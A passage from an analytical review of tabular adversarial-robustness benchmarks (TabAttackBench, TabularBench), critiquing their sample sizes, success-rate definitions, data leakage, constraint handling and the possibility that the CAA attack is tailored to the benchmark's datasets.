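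Defendants in COMPAS do have a motive to attack the model, since they would like to appear low-risk. But their age and previous convictions come from official records, and *TabAttackBench* lets the attack change them. Simonetto and colleagues' *TabularBench* instead starts from five uses in finance, healthcare and security. *TabAttackBench* lists fraud detection, cybersecurity and medical diagnosis as areas for future expansion.

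### How much 114 rows can show

A success rate is a proportion measured on a sample, so it has a margin of error. For a rate p measured on n rows, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a success rate of 50%, this gives a margin of 9.2 percentage points either way on BreastCancer's 114 test rows, 5.5 on the 320 red wines, 1.7 on COMPAS and 0.2 on Higgs. A measured 50% on BreastCancer is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 59%. The margin shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%, and comparisons between two attacks on the same rows are more precise than these margins imply. Even so, a single BreastCancer row changes the measured rate by almost a percentage point, and differences of a few points there mean very little.

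TabAttackBench averaged its results over five runs. That smooths out randomness in the attacks but doesn't reduce this margin, because every run used the same test rows.

The number of rows also affected how much each model was trained. He and colleagues trained every model for 20 passes through the data, in batches of 512 rows. BreastCancer has only 398 training rows, so each pass was a single batch and the model's parameters were updated only 20 times. On Higgs, the same settings produced about 27,000 updates. A difference in robustness between models trained on the two datasets could therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the data.

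Higgs gives by far the most precise results in the benchmark, but that precision is of little use for judging whether someone can cheat a lender. A few hundred well-chosen fraud cases would be more informative, even with a margin of error of several points.

### Successes that needed no attack

In He et al.'s definition, an adversarial example starts from a row that the model classifies correctly. However, their success rate is the number of wrong predictions after the attack divided by the number of attacked rows, and they attacked the whole test set. Rows that the model already got wrong therefore appear to count as successes.

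The results for jm1 confirm this. Logistic regression classifies 80.75% of jm1's test rows correctly. Against this model, C&W moved the rows by an average distance of 0.0000 and still had a success rate of 19.25%, which is exactly the share the model misclassified before the attack.

On COMPAS, logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 66.5%, so every attack starts with a success rate of about 33.5%. If the rows that were already wrong stay wrong, the reported rate is

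reported success = e + (1 − e) × s,

where e is the model's error before the attack and s is the success rate on rows it originally got right. C&W's reported 35.5% on this model then corresponds to an s of only 3%. A reported 50% would correspond to 25%.

For logistic regression, this head start ranges from 6% on BreastCancer to 36% on Higgs, so the raw rates are not comparable between datasets. He and colleagues wanted clean accuracy of at least 60%, because a worse model could be fooled without any attack. But against a model with 60% accuracy, every attack would still have a 40% success rate before changing any inputs.

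Subtracting the clean error from the success rate doesn't always give a sensible result either. Against FTTransformer on COMPAS, C&W again moved the rows by a distance that rounds to zero, yet its success rate was 50.7%, far above the model's clean error of 31.4%. Tiny rounding differences in the one-hot columns may have made the model misread the categories. That would be a software fault, and an attack exploiting it would fail against any system that reads categories correctly.

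### A model that had learned almost nothing

The four models' accuracies on jm1 are between 80.7% and 81.1%, barely above the 80.65% that a model would get by always predicting "no defect", because 8,779 of jm1's 10,885 pieces of software have no recorded defect.

TabAttackBench keeps the class proportions the same in the test set, so about 1,756 of its 2,177 rows should be free of defects. Multiplying each accuracy by 2,177 gives the number of rows classified correctly, which can be compared with 1,756.

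| Model | Accuracy on jm1 | Rows correct | Better than always answering "no defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 80.66% | 1,756 | 0 rows |
| Logistic regression | 80.75% | 1,758 | 2 rows |
| MLP | 80.98% | 1,763 | 7 rows |
| FTTransformer | 81.07% | 1,765 | 9 rows |

The four models might still rank risky software above safe software, which would help a team decide what to inspect first, but He et al. don't report a measure that would show this. Judging by accuracy alone, there was hardly anything to attack. The person with a motive here is a developer who wants to pass off defective code as sound, and that developer has little reason to attack a model that already classifies nearly everything as sound.

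This probably also explains a result on jm1 that puzzled He and colleagues. In their preprint, they describe a "fascinating threshold phenomenon" in which the success rate suddenly jumps from its baseline to almost 100% across several attacks and models. They suggest that the data has a critical point of vulnerability, though the journal version omits the passage. A simpler explanation is that the models predict "no defect" for almost every row. With a small budget, the only rows counted as successes are the 19% that really are defective, which the models get wrong even without an attack. The other rows lie close together, because a few enormous pieces of software stretch the scale of each column and squeeze the rest towards zero. A budget large enough to move one of these rows across the decision boundary is therefore large enough to move nearly all of them.

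jm1 also affected how the benchmark judged every other dataset. To separate effective attacks from ineffective ones, He and colleagues used the highest success rate that random noise achieved anywhere, which was 65.9%. That figure comes from the MLP on jm1. On the other datasets in the table of attack results above, noise never exceeded 50% against any of the four models. An attack with a 60% success rate on Adult would easily beat noise on Adult and still count as ineffective.

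### What audits of tabular data catch

Researchers who compare ordinary predictive models have started to check their datasets much more carefully. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, images and other non-tabular data converted to tables, artificial tasks, very small datasets, and data with quality or licensing problems. They also removed data unsuited to a random split into training and test rows. They kept only one of 11 datasets from a comparison by Gorishniy and colleagues, apparently the 2021 study that guided the choices in *TabAttackBench*.

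Some of these exclusions reflect the scope of *TabArena* more than any fault in the data. It requires between 500 and 250,000 training rows, so BreastCancer is too small and the version of Higgs used by He and colleagues is too large. More worryingly, *TabArena* found that benchmarks often used the same name for datasets with different columns, preprocessing or even prediction targets. Two attack papers that both report results on "COMPAS" may therefore have attacked different data.

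Leakage, which occurs when a model can use information during testing that it would not have in practice, is harder to spot. *TabReD* (2024), an audit by Rubachev and colleagues, found leaks in 11 of 100 datasets, including Electricity and one called "compass". *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in Electricity as a leak over time and the one in "compass" as duplicate rows. The "compass" data may be the version of COMPAS in *TabAttackBench*, which has 16,644 rows, more than twice the 7,214 in the most widely used COMPAS file.

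The Electricity dataset records the market every half hour, and conditions at 10:00 are usually much like those at 10:30. A random split can put one of these rows in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model can do well by memorizing what happened at almost the same time. Tschalzev and colleagues think the task can still be meaningful with a random split if the aim is to fill gaps in a historical record, though it may be too easy. When they treated the date as a category, all their models scored close to perfect.

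The models in *TabAttackBench* had between 66% and 77% accuracy on Electricity, so they can't have exploited the leak very well. The leak is probably not the main reason they were so easy to fool.

Leakage could still make a model seem weaker or stronger than it would be in use, depending on which columns the attacker controls. Suppose a model predicts whether a taxi passenger left a large tip, and one of its columns is the total paid, which includes the tip. (Tschalzev and colleagues found this leak in a real taxi dataset.) The model will rely heavily on the total. An attack that can edit the total will succeed easily, but the weakness would disappear in a system that had to make its prediction before the passenger paid. If the attack can't edit the total, the model will look very robust, because it can still get the right answer from the leaked column.

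Duplicates are more likely to make a model look strong. If a test row also appears in the training data, the model may have memorised it and be unusually confident, so an attack would then need a larger change to reach the decision boundary. Defences benefit even more, because adversarial training trains a model on altered copies of its training rows, and with duplicates some of those will be altered copies of test rows. Repeated rows also make the test set effectively smaller, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

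None of these audits measured how leaks affect attacks. Tschalzev and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary prediction by removing leaked columns from datasets in a popular benchmark. The leaks had inflated every model's performance, and removing them often changed which model performed best. Rankings of robust models could plausibly change too.

### What the audits leave out

*TabArena*'s ten criteria don't cover whether anyone would want to fool the model, which columns an attacker could change, or what rules the columns obey. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of methods for choosing which columns to use, built on *TabArena*'s standards and kept 71 of 368 candidate datasets. Its eight criteria don't cover attackers or constraints either. These omissions are reasonable, since neither project set out to study attacks.

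A researcher therefore can't simply run attacks on an audited collection. Some of the criteria even work against security research. Erickson and colleagues left out data that changes over time because random splits don't suit it. That rule tends to exclude data on fraud, phishing and network intrusion, the fields where adversarial examples matter most, while a dataset of wine measurements could pass all ten criteria.

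## Five datasets chosen for their rules: TabularBench

Audits such as *TabArena* don't check what rules a dataset's columns obey. Simonetto and colleagues made such rules a condition of entry to their 2024 benchmark, *TabularBench*. A dataset had to meet four criteria:

- It is public, with clear definitions of its columns and preprocessing.
- It comes from a real application and contains no simulated data.
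- It supports a meaningful choice between two classes.
- Its columns have known relations, or relations that follow directly from their definitions.

TabularBench describes its review of datasets as extensive, and only five passed. Neural networks with similar clean accuracy differed enormously under attack on four of the datasets, while every network withstood the attacks on the fifth. The criteria suit research on attacks that have to obey rules, but a dataset can meet them even if nobody would want to attack a model trained on it.

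### The five datasets

| Dataset | What the attack tries to achieve | Rows | Columns | Constraints | Share of rows in the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Botnet traffic passes as legitimate | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Lending Club | A loan that will default looks sound | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
| Malware | A malicious Windows program passes as harmless | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 54.5% |
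| URL | A phishing address passes as legitimate | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| WiDS | An intensive-care patient who will die looks likely to survive | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 8.6% |

The appendix gives different figures for two of the datasets. It lists 47 columns for Lending Club because one-hot encoding splits the categories. It also lists 10 constraints for Lending Club instead of 9, and 30 for WiDS instead of 31.

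In CTU, each row gives the total packets, bytes and durations of traffic on commonly used ports. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 columns. The malware columns record which libraries and functions a program imports, along with statistics such as how often each byte value occurs. The URL columns include properties of the address, such as its length, and outside information, such as its page rank.

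Every row in the Lending Club data is a loan that the company approved, although the benchmark's summary describes the data as accepted and rejected requests. The "rejected" class consists of loans that borrowers failed to repay. The data excludes people the lender turned down, who had an obvious reason to falsify an application.

Simonetto and colleagues prepared these loans more carefully than most researchers, removing every column that a lender would not have at the time of the request. They warn that many shared versions of the data leak the outcome. Their best model has a ROC AUC of only 0.72, while models that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on loans from the same lender reached about 0.90, so the two versions probably contain very different information about who will repay.

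### How a rule voids an attack

The table shows four of the rules, each with a hypothetical row that would break it. The Lending Club rule comes from Simonetto's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, which includes the benchmark.

| Dataset | Rule | Impossible row |
|---|---|---|
| URL | The hostname is no longer than the whole address | A 25-character address with a 30-character hostname |
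| URL | An address containing "http" also contains a slash | One "http" and no slashes |
| Lending Club | Open credit accounts cannot outnumber all credit accounts | 12 open accounts out of 9 |
| CTU | A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes | 10 packets carrying 20,000 bytes |

Suppose a phishing address has 80 characters, 30 of them in the hostname, and the model has learned that long addresses are suspicious. An attack cuts the recorded length to 25 but leaves the hostname at 30. The model now classifies the row as legitimate, but no such address can exist, because the hostname is longer than the whole address. The benchmark discards the altered row, restores the original and counts it as correctly classified. To succeed, the attack would have to shorten the hostname too, which uses more of its budget and might change the prediction again.

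Some rules reflect what an attacker needs as well as what is possible. In CTU, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, presumably because an infected computer still has to do its work. Other rules depend on the training data. Simonetto and colleagues set the range of each Lending Club column by its most extreme values in that data, so outliers widen the range.

### Similar accuracy, very different robustness

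TabularBench covers five neural network designs for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs some inputs more heavily than others. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each of its weights, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME first trains by filling in missing values. The attack combines a fast gradient method with a slower evolutionary search, both designed to follow the datasets' rules.

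The table gives the 2024 results for models without any defence. Each pair of figures shows the percentages of the attacked class that the model classified correctly before and after the attack.

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
| Lending Club | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
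| Malware | 95 → 94 | 95 → 94 | 95 → 95 | 93 → 93 | 99 → 97 |
| URL | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| WiDS | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 63.8 | 79.8 → 5.3 |

On CTU, the models' clean scores differ by at most three percentage points, but their scores under attack range from 0% to 95.3%. Someone choosing a botnet detector by clean accuracy could easily have picked TabNet, which missed every botnet row after the attack.

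STG's score of 63.8 on WiDS comes from the benchmark's detailed results. The main table gives 50.3, which is also VIME's score and looks like a copying error. With 63.8, STG comes first or joint first on every dataset except malware.

Each of these results describes a single trained network, so they don't establish that STG is the most robust design. Simonetto and colleagues ran every test with five random seeds, but the clean scores are identical across seeds, so they must have repeated only the attack. Training the same design again might produce a network that relies on different columns.

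The CTU results suggest that this matters. Twelve of the benchmark's 60 CTU models, from three different designs, have the same precision and recall to three decimals. Each caught 388 botnet rows and raised seven false alarms. They probably all learned the same simple pattern, and the attack fooled almost none of them. One of the twelve, a TabNet trained on real and synthetic rows, stayed at 95.3% under attack, while the TabNet trained only on real rows fell to zero. The columns a model relies on may therefore matter more than its design.

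### Attacks that ignore the rules

Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the rules. These usually did less damage than attacks that followed the rules, even though they should be more powerful because they can make any change within the budget. The results on the URL data show how much ignoring the rules can alter a ranking.

| Model on URL | Caught before the attack | After an attack that respects the rules | After an attack that ignores them |
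|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 93.3% | 58.0% | 59.6% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 49.5% | 53.3% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 11.0% | 29.9% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 10.8% | 90.1% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.9% | 82.5% |

RLN and TabTransformer are the two weakest models against the attack that respects the rules, but they look strongest against the attack that ignores the rules. A company that used the last column to choose a model would pick RLN, and a phisher who understood the rules could then evade it most of the time.

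The scoring counts impossible rows as failures, so an attack that ignores the rules can fool the model constantly and still get almost no credit. RLN's 90.1% therefore mostly measures how often the attack broke a rule.

On Lending Club, the attack that ignored the rules had almost no effect on any model, with or without a defence. Ranking models by their performance under this attack would therefore give the same order as ranking them by clean performance. Lending Club has fewer rules than URL, so the number of rules doesn't reliably indicate how much they restrict an attack. An attack can easily satisfy "the hostname is no longer than the address" by accident, but it would rarely satisfy a rule that fixes one column as an exact function of several others.

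The gap between the two kinds of attack also depends on the model. After adversarial training, it shrank to three points or less for all five designs on URL, but Simonetto and colleagues don't explain why.

TabularBench goes too far in concluding that, for models without adversarial training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules has no relation to robustness to attacks that follow them. The correlation across models is only 0.15 on Lending Club, but it is 0.62 on WiDS, which is very unlikely to be chance. The rules can change which model looks best, so researchers need to include them, but they don't change the ranking completely on every dataset.

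### When every model survives

On the malware dataset, the undefended models still detected between 93% and 97% of malicious programs after the attack. The attack barely affected any of them, so a dataset like this can't be used to rank models by robustness. Their order mostly reflects how many programs each model detected before the attack. For example, TabNet has the highest score under attack, even though its detection rate fell the most, from 99% to 97%.

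Even these small differences may be noise. In the main table, every malware percentage is a whole number, while those for the other datasets have decimals. Simonetto and colleagues may have rounded the malware figures, or they may have attacked only 100 programs. With 100 programs, the margin of error around a score of 95% is about four points either way.

Electricity in *TabAttackBench* is equally useless for ranking models, because nearly every attack succeeded there.

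The malware task may be robust, meaning that no allowed change makes the model classify a malicious program as harmless. Or such changes may exist and the attack failed to find them. A single valid row that fools the model would prove the second explanation.

There are good reasons to suspect that the attack was too weak. It had only ten gradient steps and 100 rounds of evolutionary search to explore 24,222 columns, most of which appear in every rule. The benchmark's standard L2 limit of 0.5 may also have ruled out the most useful changes. If each import column holds either 0 or 1, the limit prevents the attack from adding or removing even one import, just as it can prevent a change of category. The models would then look robust mainly because of the limit.

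Raising the budget is a simple check. On URL, an adversarially trained TabNet caught 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack at the standard budget, but none when Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget to 5.

*TabularBench* describes the malware models as "completely robust" and leaves the dataset out of its later experiments on defences. Elsewhere it is more careful and describes the dataset only as very robust to this attack. It also argues, sensibly, for keeping the dataset because a hard dataset is useful for testing future attacks. Attacking 1,000 malware rows took between 16 and 67 minutes, depending on the model, compared with about three minutes at most on the other datasets.

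Researchers can therefore use the malware data to compare attacks, since a better attack would stand out immediately, but they can't yet use it to compare models.

### How many rows are left to attack

Only about 1,400 of CTU's 198,128 rows are botnet traffic, and most of those are in the training set. The test set contains 407, a count that can be inferred from the benchmark's leaderboard because it reports scores to six decimals. A score of 0.953317 is 388 divided by 407, and the other scores are also multiples of 1/407. If a model detects 388 of the botnet rows, only those 388 are left to attack.

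With 407 rows, VIME's score of 40.8% under attack has a margin of error of about five points either way. That is precise enough to separate VIME from models at 0% and 95%, but finer comparisons are meaningless, since the difference between 95.1% and 95.3% is a single row.

URL is much smaller than CTU, but half of its rows are phishing addresses. Its test set contains about 1,430 of them, three and a half times as many attackable rows as CTU has. The number of test rows in the attacked class is a better measure of a dataset's size than the total number of rows when evaluating attacks.

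### A score that ignores false alarms

The benchmark attacks only one class, so its main score is that class's recall, as Simonetto acknowledges in the thesis. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model that labels every address as phishing would score 100%, whatever the attacker does.

This affects some of the best results. Adversarial training appears to make TabNet the most robust model on URL. It catches 99.5% of phishing addresses before the attack and 91.8% after it. However, its accuracy on the balanced test set is only 70%, so it also flags about 59% of legitimate addresses, which makes it unusable as a filter.

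The problem is worse when the attacked class is rare. In a 2024 screenshot of the CTU leaderboard, the STG model with the highest score under attack caught 400 of the 407 botnet rows. Its precision was 1.3%, so it must also have flagged about 31,000 legitimate rows.

Simonetto and colleagues knew that some models had collapsed in this way. They left those models out of their main figures and published precision and other measures for all of them. But in the thesis's table of the best defences, six of the 20 scores are 100%, and the detailed results show that all six belong to models that flag every row or nearly every row. The table is meant to show that combining adversarial training with generated rows works better than adversarial training alone, so its evidence is weaker than it looks.

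### A test on a bank's own data

Simonetto also repeated the experiments on 1,093,587 records from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. This is a rare test of whether results from public datasets hold for a company's own data. The table compares the undefended models on the bank's records with those on Lending Club, the public dataset closest in field.

| Model | Lending Club, before → after attack | Bank, before → after attack |
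|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.4 → 53.6 | 73.4 → 73.0 |
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 7.9 | 23.6 → 19.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 2.4 | 73.9 → 8.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.4 | 78.3 → 26.2 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 0.0 | 74.3 → 43.3 |

STG was the most robust model on both datasets, which is some evidence that its advantage is real. The rest of the ranking differed between the two. RLN was the least robust model on Lending Club but the second most robust on the bank's dataset.

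The advice about defences did not carry over reliably either. On the public datasets, adding generated rows to adversarial training improved the score in 18 of 20 comparisons, including the six with collapsed models. At the bank, it helped two of five designs and cut STG's score under attack from 77.4% to 39.2%. The bank's best practical option was RLN with adversarial training alone, which raised robust accuracy from 43.3% to 75.5% and barely affected ordinary performance.

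One bank is a small sample, and outsiders can't check the result because the data is private. The bank's dataset is the most realistic in the project, but it would fail the benchmark's first criterion because it isn't public.

### What the criteria select for

Each criterion has a reasonable purpose. Clear definitions and known relations let researchers write the rules, and the URL results show how misleading a test can be when the attack ignores those rules. Simonetto and colleagues restricted the benchmark to datasets with two classes because they found no public ones with more classes and known rules. They excluded simulated data because they wanted to represent real uses in finance, healthcare and security.

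Choosing datasets for their rules narrows the selection. Three of the five datasets come from computer security, and fields such as insurance, advertising and tax are absent. TabularBench cannot use data from a bank that hides its column names to protect customers, even if criminals attack the bank's models every day. The results therefore apply best to systems with well-documented columns, which may not be typical.

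The criteria may also be looser than the short list of datasets suggests. BreastCancer, one of the datasets in *TabAttackBench*, is public and real and has two classes. For each of ten measurements, it records the average and the largest value, and the largest value cannot be below the average. The dataset therefore appears to meet all four criteria. Simonetto and colleagues don't list the datasets they rejected, so it is unclear why this one is missing. They may have applied further standards, such as a minimum size.

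A dataset can have known rules but no plausible attacker. WiDS has about 30 known rules, but it is hard to think of anyone who would carry out the benchmark's attack. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such a model to decide which patients need care most urgently. A relative or doctor trying to secure a bed would then want the patient to look sicker, but the benchmark's attack makes dying patients look likely to survive. WiDS is still useful for testing whether an attack can satisfy medical rules, but the attack's success rate doesn't measure a threat to hospitals.

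A fifth criterion could fix this by requiring a named attacker who gains from the wrong answer and controls some of the columns. CTU, malware and URL would pass easily. Lending Club would pass too, with reservations about the missing applicants.

### Little sign of growth since 2024

Simonetto and colleagues invited others to contribute datasets, models and attacks. TabularBench's online documentation still lists the original five datasets and five designs, along with three attacks, all from the same research group. An undated page on the Luxembourg Institute of Health's research portal lists four Scopus citations of *TabularBench*. That count may be somewhat out of date, but it suggests that few outside researchers have built on the benchmark or tested its conclusions.

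## An attack developed and scored on the same datasets

Every robustness score in TabularBench comes from one attack, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), designed by the same three researchers who created the benchmark. They and their colleagues had already used all five of the benchmark's datasets to develop or test CAA and its components. CAA could therefore be a benchmark-tailored attack, meaning that its success depends on peculiarities of these datasets and it would do much worse on new data from the same field. The overlap alone doesn't show that it is, and the published experiments give evidence for and against it.

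### How CAA works

CAA runs two attacks in turn. The first, CAPGD, is a version of PGD that takes the feasibility constraints into account. It looks for a row x within the budget that maximises

loss(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is and the sum covers every rule ω in Ω. For example, Simonetto and colleagues require a Lending Club loan to run for 36 or 60 months, so a term of 40 months has a penalty of 4.

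CAPGD repeats these steps ten times:

1. Work out which small change to the row would most increase the objective, and step in that direction.
2. Blend the step with the previous one, so that the search keeps some momentum.
3. Repair any broken rule that sets a single column equal to a formula, by overwriting the column with the formula's result.
4. Pull the row back if it is now further than ε from the original.
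5. Keep the row if it is the best so far. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled.

It does all this from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget.

MOEVA, a genetic search, attacks the rows on which CAPGD fails. It starts with copies of the original row, then mixes pairs of rows and changes some values at random to produce 100 new candidates. It scores each candidate on the model's confidence in the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty, and keeps the 200 candidates that best balance these three measures. It repeats this for 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 queries to the model per row. MOEVA needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it can also attack random forests, which provide no gradient.

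### What each component contributes

The table averages the results of Simonetto and colleagues over their five undefended networks. The first four numeric columns give the percentage of the attacked class that the models still classified correctly, and the last three give running times in seconds.

| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD time | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
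| URL | 93.4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 3 | 95 | 44 |
| Lending Club | 67.7 | 18.3 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 3 | 70 | 37 |
| CTU | 95.9 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 6 | 113 | 128 |
| WiDS | 76.5 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 45.2 | 3 | 61 | 45 |

On URL and Lending Club, the two components do equally well on average but succeed on partly different rows, so running both helps. On CTU, CAPGD never succeeds and only adds to the running time.

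CAA runs both of its component attacks and counts a success by either, so it can hardly do worse than they do. Beating them is therefore no evidence that it would work on other datasets. Simonetto and colleagues state that CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, but three of the 17 appear to be ties with MOEVA on CTU.

The outside competition was also weak. Of the attacks Simonetto and colleagues list, only their own group's can handle relations between columns. LowProFool, an attack for continuous columns, produced valid adversarial examples from only three original rows across all the networks and datasets. BF*, an older search method, narrowly beat CAA on one network but was up to 418 times slower. The scoring rejects impossible rows, which favours attacks built to avoid them. This is fair, since an impossible row poses no threat, but it means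 CAA has faced little competition from other attacks built the same way.

### Three years with the same data

MOEVA first appeared in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021). In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues combined MOEVA with gradient attacks to make the first version of CAA. The final CAA paper and TabularBench followed in 2024.

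| Dataset | MOEVA, 2021 | First CAA, 2023 | Final CAA, 2024 | TabularBench, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lending Club | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CTU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malware | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| WiDS | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 preprint that MOEVA "was designed for the same datasets of our study".

Malware may not be a fresh test, even though the CAA papers don't use it, because the 2021 version has the same number of programs and columns as the one in TabularBench. In the 2021 experiment, MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for 39% of the malicious programs that a random forest had detected, with an L2 limit of 0.2 instead of TabularBench's 0.5. Since at least one accurate malware model can be fooled, the dataset's rules alone can't explain why TabularBench's networks seemed almost immune,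 though the networks may really be harder to fool.

### Which parts fit which rules

Simonetto and colleagues removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. The table again gives the average percentage still classified correctly, so a higher figure means a weaker attack. It omits CTU, where no version succeeded.

| Version of CAPGD | URL | Lending Club | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 |
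| Without the repair step | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| Without adaptive step sizes | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 |
| Without the random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| Without the start from the original row | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 |

The repair step makes a difference only on Lending Club. It can enforce a rule only if the rule is an equation with a single column on the left, such as the formula for the monthly instalment based on the loan amount, interest rate and term. Five of the nine Lending Club rules in the 2023 preprint are equalities, while the URL rules are inequalities and if-then statements. CTU has two equalities, but each sets one sum of columns equal to another, so the repair step has no single column to overwrite.

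This is the clearest case of a design choice that suits one dataset, but it is still sensible because many real tables have a column, such as total debt, that a formula determines exactly. Adaptive step sizes help on all three datasets, most of all on WiDS, which the group had not used before 2024. That is some evidence that CAPGD's main improvement generalizes.

The results on CTU show which kinds of rules the design handles badly. Simonetto and colleagues split the dataset's 360 rules into groups and ran CAPGD enforcing only some of them at a time. With only the 34 limits on packet size, CAPGD reduced VIME's score from 95.1% to zero. With only one of the two sum equations, which involves 90 columns, it failed against all five networks. With only the 324 rules that prevent one statistic from exceeding another, it had almost no effect, but with a random tenth of those rules it reduced VIME's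 score to 11.3%. On a new dataset with many overlapping rules, or with one rule that involves dozens of columns, CAA would probably have to rely on MOEVA alone.

The group also adjusted MOEVA to its datasets. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues started from copies of the original row because this worked better than random rows in preliminary experiments. They set the L2 limit at 0.2 for Lending Club and 4 for CTU. After a trial run on CTU made slow progress, they raised the number of generations there from 100 to 1,000, which increased the success rate from 13% to 100%.

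The final version of CAA again uses 100 generations, with the same L2 limit of 0.5 for every dataset. Uniform settings leave less room to tailor the attack to each dataset, but here they also made some models look much safer than they were.

| CTU network | 100 generations | 200 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
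| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

TabularBench's standard test runs the search for 100 generations, so RLN appears there as one of the most robust botnet detectors. When the search runs longer, RLN misses nearly every botnet row.

More searching doesn't always make an attack stronger. On Lending Club, raising the number of generations to 1,000 increased TabTransformer's score under attack from 7.9% to 10.5%. MOEVA sometimes discards a valid adversarial example for a candidate that balances its three objectives differently. Simonetto and colleagues found that keeping ten times as many candidates solved the problem but made the search 3.4 times slower. So an attack with fixed settings can be too weak for one dataset and poorly balanced for another, even if nobody tailored it to particular datasets.

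### An earlier attack that lost its strength

CAPGD is an improved version of CPGD, the group's gradient attack from 2021. The 2024 paper reports that CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 percentage points more than earlier gradient attacks. The 81-point difference is on the URL dataset, where TabTransformer's accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues had reported a very different result for CPGD on the same dataset, with a TabTransformer of the same clean accuracy. CPGD reduced the network's accuracy to 21.8%, and CAPGD reduced it to 19.3%. CPGD did better than CAPGD on four of the six undefended networks for URL and Lending Club.

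The 2024 paper doesn't explain the change, but CPGD's settings may have weakened the attack. Its step size shrinks on a fixed schedule, and with ten iterations, each step is a tenth as long as the one before. If each gradient is scaled to length one, as in the preprint, the steps together cover at most a ninth of the budget. In 2021, CPGD ran for 1,000 iterations and had no such limit. But the preprint describes the same schedule with ten iterations, so the code probably changed in some other way too.

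Whatever the cause, the 81 points are a poor measure of how much CAPGD improves on CPGD. This problem is separate from tailoring, although the two can look the same in a results table. A new attack can beat an old one because its designers fitted it to the data, or because they ran the old one with unsuitable settings.

### Attacks that work only on categories

In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues similarly criticise three attacks that handle only categorical columns and whose developers tested them only on tables made up entirely of such columns. Datasets in this line of work include intrusion-prevention system records with 1,103 columns and health records with 4,130.

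An all-categorical table makes an attacker's job simpler in some ways. The attacker has to choose which entries to change and which of the listed values to put there, but never has to choose a step size, round a number or keep a total equal to the sum of its parts. A high success rate on such data therefore doesn't indicate how the attack would do on loan applications, where income is a number and the debt columns have to add up. Converting the numbers into bands would let the attack run, but the bands would hide small changes and could break exact relations.

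It is fair to say that these attacks apply only in limited settings, but that doesn't show they are tailored to a benchmark. Someone trying to evade a system that processes a long list of security events has good reason to use an attack built for long lists of categories. The developers would be overreaching only if they presented their results as evidence about tabular models in general.

The same reasoning applies to CAA. None of the four datasets in its 2024 paper has thousands of columns that can each take only a few values. The closest dataset in TabularBench is malware, where CAA barely lowered the networks' scores. CAA's success on loans and web addresses is therefore a poor guide to success on large categorical tables, and vice versa.

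### Fitting a target or fitting an accident

Real attackers adapt to their targets. A fraudster trying to get past one bank's model will study its application form, learn which figures the bank cross-checks and try different approaches until one works. An attack tailored to a dataset can realistically simulate this behavior. Tailoring is a problem only when the attack relies on something that is true of the dataset but not of the system it represents.

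A hostname can never be longer than the whole web address, so an attack that respects this rule should also work on phishing pages collected next year. The permitted range of a Lending Club column, however, depends on outliers in the training data. An attack that succeeded mainly by pushing incomes towards those of a few unusual borrowers could fail at a lender that caps or checks incomes.

To tell the two apart, one can ask whether the feature would still be present in data collected from another organisation. The attacker must also be able to find out about the feature. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues tested attackers who had no access to the target model and built adversarial examples on a substitute. Those who also ignored the rules of the data failed completely. CAA's success thus depends on knowing the rules. An attacker could plausibly know them for web addresses, whose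 format is public, but less plausibly for columns that a bank computes internally.

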